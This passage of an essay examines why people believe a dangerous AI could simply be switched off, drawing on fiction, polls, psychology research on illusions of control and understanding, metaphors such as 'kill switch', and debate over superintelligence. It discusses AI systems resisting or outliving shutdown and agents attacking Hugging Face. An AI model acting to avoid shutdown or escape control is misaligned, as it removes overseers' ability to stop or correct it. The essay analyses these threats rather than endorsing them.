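In the same survey, 77% of those who did best on the test thought the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who did worst. This suggests that people who know less about AI worry less about it, but the test included questions about deception and shutdown, so some of the link is built into the test. The low scorers were also less impressed by the possible benefits, so they may have had weaker opinions overall.

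Surveys from 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have included a direct question about whether a dangerous AI could be shut down. In polls, most Americans want an off switch, and many doubt that people will stay in control. The story may therefore persist more because people repeat it, or hope it is true, than because they firmly believe it.

### A quick ending

Television writers may have used the spoken order because it is a convenient way to end an episode. It takes a minute of screen time, can be filmed cheaply with a little smoke, and lets a person win by being clever. *Star Trek* fits this explanation, since Kirk defeated about four machines by talking to them in thirteen months of weekly episodes. The films *2001* and *Colossus* had more time to fill, and their computers are much harder to stop. But these are only a few cases, and the explanation is still a guess about what the writers were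 thinking.

The same explanation applies to the runaway machine, because a story needs a threat as much as an ending. The West Coast Stat Views blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) discusses the idea that any sufficiently complex system will suddenly become superintelligent and acquire a fierce survival instinct. It traces the idea at least as far back as a minor 1965 Arthur C. Clarke story and attributes it to "equal parts anthropomorphism and narrative necessity". That may well be how the idea became popular, but if making a good plot is a reason to dismiss the danger, it is also a reason to dismiss the off switch.

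The story's convenience for writers doesn't explain why anybody else would take it as a guide to real machines. People use fiction as shorthand when they argue about AI. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation cites Asimov's laws of robotics and the television series *Black Mirror* as examples. It is harder to show that such stories change what people believe.

The best-known research on AI stories is a 2019 review of 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge. They sorted the contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that AI will give its owners power over others goes with the fear that the AI will turn against them. Cave and Dihal argued that control connects each hope to its fear. If so, the stop command is a useful device because it restores control and turns a frightening story back into a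 hopeful one. But their review covered the contents of the stories and did not measure their effect on audiences.

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan also surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about eight common stories of what AI might do. Only two, about AI making life easier and making it longer, caused more excitement than concern. In 2018, the Royal Society's *AI Narratives* project warned that popular portrayals concentrate on humanlike robots and extreme outcomes, which could distort public debate. Such distortion seems likely, but none of this research tested whether people who watch Kirk defeat a computer become more likely to trust an off switch.

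The endless task has at least one serious advocate. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* reports that Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, has been writing an open letter to a future AI, hoping to persuade it not to kill everyone. His arguments include "philosophical landmines", problems so hard that they might halt the machine forever. He would hold these in reserve and first try to convince the AI that cooperating with people is in its interest. Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University, objects that the AI would presumably want to keep growing whatever anybody told it. Turchin himself puts the chance of turning such a powerful and hostile AI friendly at 1%.

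### Machines that do stop

A simpler explanation is that people believe machines stop on command because nearly all of them do. Someone who switches off a phone, a kettle or a computer three times a day does so about 11,000 times in ten years. If it worked every time, the failure rate is very probably below 3 in 11,000, or about 0.03%, by the statistical rule of three.

People have also used programs that freeze and won't close. When they hold down the power button, the computer turns off. This experience leads them to expect that cutting the power will always work, even when a command to close a program fails.

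Past success in switching off kettles and frozen programs is excellent evidence that the next kettle will switch off, and fairly good evidence that most current AI will too. Biyani and colleagues found that recent models nearly always stopped when they could check who was asking. But neither a kettle nor a frozen program can foresee being switched off or gain anything by avoiding it. Ten thousand more successes with such machines would provide very little evidence about a machine that could do both.

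A related mistake is to confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a psychology paper, gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press and don't care about radio waves. Anybody can operate an off switch, so people may feel that they also know what would have to happen inside an AI company for one to work.

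Familiarity with AI may reassure people. Bryson Gillette found that 39% of people who used AI tools every day and 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, among the highest figures for any group. But people who already like AI probably use it more, and the question wasn't about shutdown.

Experience is probably the best of the five explanations because it doesn't require people to be irrational. Switching off a machine has worked all their lives, so they expect it to work on a kind of machine nobody has encountered. The direct evidence for this explanation is still weak, since nobody seems to have asked people why they think a switch would work.

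### A switch with two positions

The words "switch" and "plug" may also make the problem look simpler than it is. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026), an article on metaphors for AI, quotes George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's definition of metaphor as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". Lakoff and Johnson were interested in metaphors that organise a whole subject. For instance, people who talk about arguments as if they were wars attack positions and defend claims, and may stop noticing that the two sides could be working something out together.

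Someone who thinks of AI in terms of a light switch is likely to assume, without noticing, that there is a single control with two positions, that it is within reach and works at once, and that whoever turns the AI off can turn it on again. The AI Policy Institute describes a more complicated set of controls. Some limit access to the specialised chips that AI needs, some cut off a model's users or restrict its abilities, and others cut the power or the network connection. Several organisations might have to act, and some of the controls work by degrees.

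The term "kill switch" makes stopping the machine sound as easy as turning off a lamp. But people kill living things, so the word "kill" also makes the machine sound like an animal that might not want to die.

Several writers think metaphors like these do harm. Nerlich (2024), in a blog post for the University of Nottingham, quotes Dominik Lukes's warning that metaphors "give an illusion of understanding AI" to people who don't know how it works. The Conversation (2026) argues that misleading metaphors feed both hype and fear and weaken regulation. These arguments are sensible, but they don't measure the metaphors' effect. A pollster could test it by asking half of a sample about a "guaranteed off switch" and the other half about a legal duty to be able to suspend a system in stages. If support or confidence differed much between the two groups, the metaphor would be partly responsible for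 people's views.

People also need metaphors to think about anything new. The Rockefeller Foundation essay cites 1965, when President Johnson's advisers argued over Vietnam by comparing it with earlier crises. A crude comparison can be a starting point, and a misleading name doesn't have to produce a misleading policy. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, calls for much more than a single switch.

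### Feeling in control

Two well-known findings in psychology seem to fit the story, but neither comes from a study of AI.

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people sometimes act as if they could influence pure chance. She defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. In one experiment, people bet on who would draw the higher card. According to *Illusion of control*, an entry on a behavioural-economics website, they bet almost 50% more against a nervous-looking opponent than against a confident one, although an opponent's nerves don't affect which card is drawn.

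*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) recounts another experiment, in which some people chose their own lottery ticket and others received one at random. When Langer offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. A person with a hand on a switch might similarly feel more in control than they are.

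The lottery result has not held up well. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 article reporting four failed attempts to reproduce results like Langer's. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. They had expected the effect to be robust, but found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it actually improved their chances. In one experiment, each person got 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. People who chose their number and people who were assigned one both bet 21 cents on average.

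Klusowski and colleagues suggest that Langer's choosers may simply have liked their tickets, which had different football players on them, or expected to regret selling a winner. They also point out that choosers can look more confident even when choosing hasn't changed what anybody believes. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 believe that the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all 30 take the middle ticket and think they have a better chance than the rest. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of the 30 get that ticket.

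Monson and colleagues repeated the last of the 17 experiments with 3,064 people, who estimated how likely each of three boxes was to contain a prize. About 22% gave the boxes unequal odds, whether they had chosen a box or received one at random. Superstitious people were more likely to do so.

Psychologists have not proved that people overrate any control they choose for themselves, so it would be a mistake to explain faith in the off switch that way. But the later experiments mainly tested choice, not Langer's card game, in which people bet against a nervous opponent. The card game is perhaps the better comparison, since a chatbot that makes silly mistakes might also lead people to bet too much on beating it, though this is conjecture. Unlike a lottery player, the owner of a data centre also has some real control.

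### Feeling informed

The other finding has held up better. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate their understanding of how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how people first rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then explained four of them in writing, step by step, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's account and rated themselves again.

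People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They had overestimated it more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers reported the same overestimate in experts and children. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) tested children from kindergarten to the fourth grade.

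This fits the off switch fairly well. "You just unplug it" describes what the switch does, and a person can say it without knowing who would notice the danger, which machines would have to stop, or what would happen to copies elsewhere.

There is some doubt about why trying to explain something lowers people's confidence that they understand it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found the usual drop in the first of three experiments, which had 240 participants. But in all three, people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood other things. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. Failing to explain something may therefore make people feel generally ignorant, as well as showing them a particular gap in their knowledge. People also tend to give lower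 ratings the second time they are asked, so two of the experiments included a group that explained nothing.

Researchers could run the same experiment on AI shutdowns. People would rate how well they understand how a company would shut down a dangerous model, write out the steps, and rate their understanding again. A second group would give the same two ratings but explain how a zip works in between. If both groups' ratings fell equally, the drop would reflect a general loss of confidence and be little evidence about shutdowns in particular. Nobody seems to have tried this, so applying the illusion to the off switch is still a guess, though a good one.

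### Who gains from an easy remedy

Politicians and companies might also keep repeating the story because it reassures people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* argues that everyone wants to feel in control. Its pollster found that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% expected it to be more harmful.

A kill switch suits politicians because it offers voters safety without taking the technology away. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI, and only 21% preferred the ban. The off switch had the support of 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Politicians therefore have something to gain from proposing one, but these figures don't show that this is why they propose it or that the proposal is bad.

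The explanation works less well for AI companies, because a firm that wanted to calm its customers would be unlikely to tell them that its product might kill them. NDTV reports that an Anthropic co-founder told the BBC that kill switches may need to be mandatory. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes several Anthropic employees saying in public that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, argues that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards.

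Warnings may be good advertising, because only a very powerful product could be so dangerous, and big companies may be able to afford a mandatory switch more easily than small ones. But if self-interest explains reassurance and alarm equally well, it doesn't explain much about either. Newport, a critic of these companies, mentions OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public as one possible motive for its recklessness. But he says that the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he thinks their main motive is sincere belief in a futuristic mission.

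### Is the runaway machine the fantasy?

Newport thinks the more important question is why anybody believes in a runaway superintelligence. He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. In his view, the claim that models will design ever better successors is a Silicon Valley story from the 1960s that lets people avoid the technical details.

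In his earlier essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport compares the discussion to a talk at a bioethics conference on the best fence for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker expected anyone to clone a dinosaur soon. He traces the belief to people who worried about extreme risks and had for years asked what would happen *if* a superintelligence existed. When ChatGPT appeared and anything seemed possible, many of them began to ask what would happen *when* it existed, without ever showing how anyone would build it.

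This describes some people fairly, but it only explains why they became confident and doesn't show that they are wrong. One of the longest replies to the essay is from a reader who works on superintelligence safety and agrees with Newport that language models won't reach superintelligence. He argues that human brains run on some kind of algorithm, that researchers may eventually find it, and that a faster version on chips would be superintelligent. He thinks there is a roughly even chance of this happening within 20 years. If thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and founders of the field were warning that it could wipe out humanity, he would want the talk on fences.

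Some of Newport's evidence is also out of date. In the dinosaur essay, which he wrote soon after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, he said the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. By the following July, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face. A reader of the later essay objects that the best models scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, but 62.7% on the standard set-up. Either score shows very rapid progress over a few months, though a high score on one test is a long way from superintelligence.

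Newport thinks AI can still do harm. He calls the experiments behind the Hugging Face attack reckless and compares them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more computer attacks of this kind and thinks companies could avoid them by following ordinary safety rules. If he is right, the world still needs off switches, but for existing agents, which would be much easier to stop than a superintelligence as long as somebody noticed in time.

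Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the debate about kill switches can encourage the misleading idea that AI's greatest risk is developing a will of its own. He thinks people's growing dependence on AI is a more concrete danger. The word "kill" and most of the films support his complaint, since they present the machine as a rebel.

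A program can be hard to stop even if it has no will of its own. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. He designed it to check whether each machine already had a copy. He worried that programmers would defeat it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it install another one every seventh time a machine reported one. The worm spread much faster than he expected and overloaded computers across the country. Morris and a friend then sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late.

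The Morris worm had no desires and was far less intelligent than an insect, but it was hard to stop because it had spread to too many places and had blocked the route the stop order had to take.

Dependence can have the same effect. A simple scheduling program would obey a stop order at once, but if a hospital couldn't manage without the program, nobody would dare to give the order. So the more concrete danger Ganascia describes is also a reason to worry about the switch.
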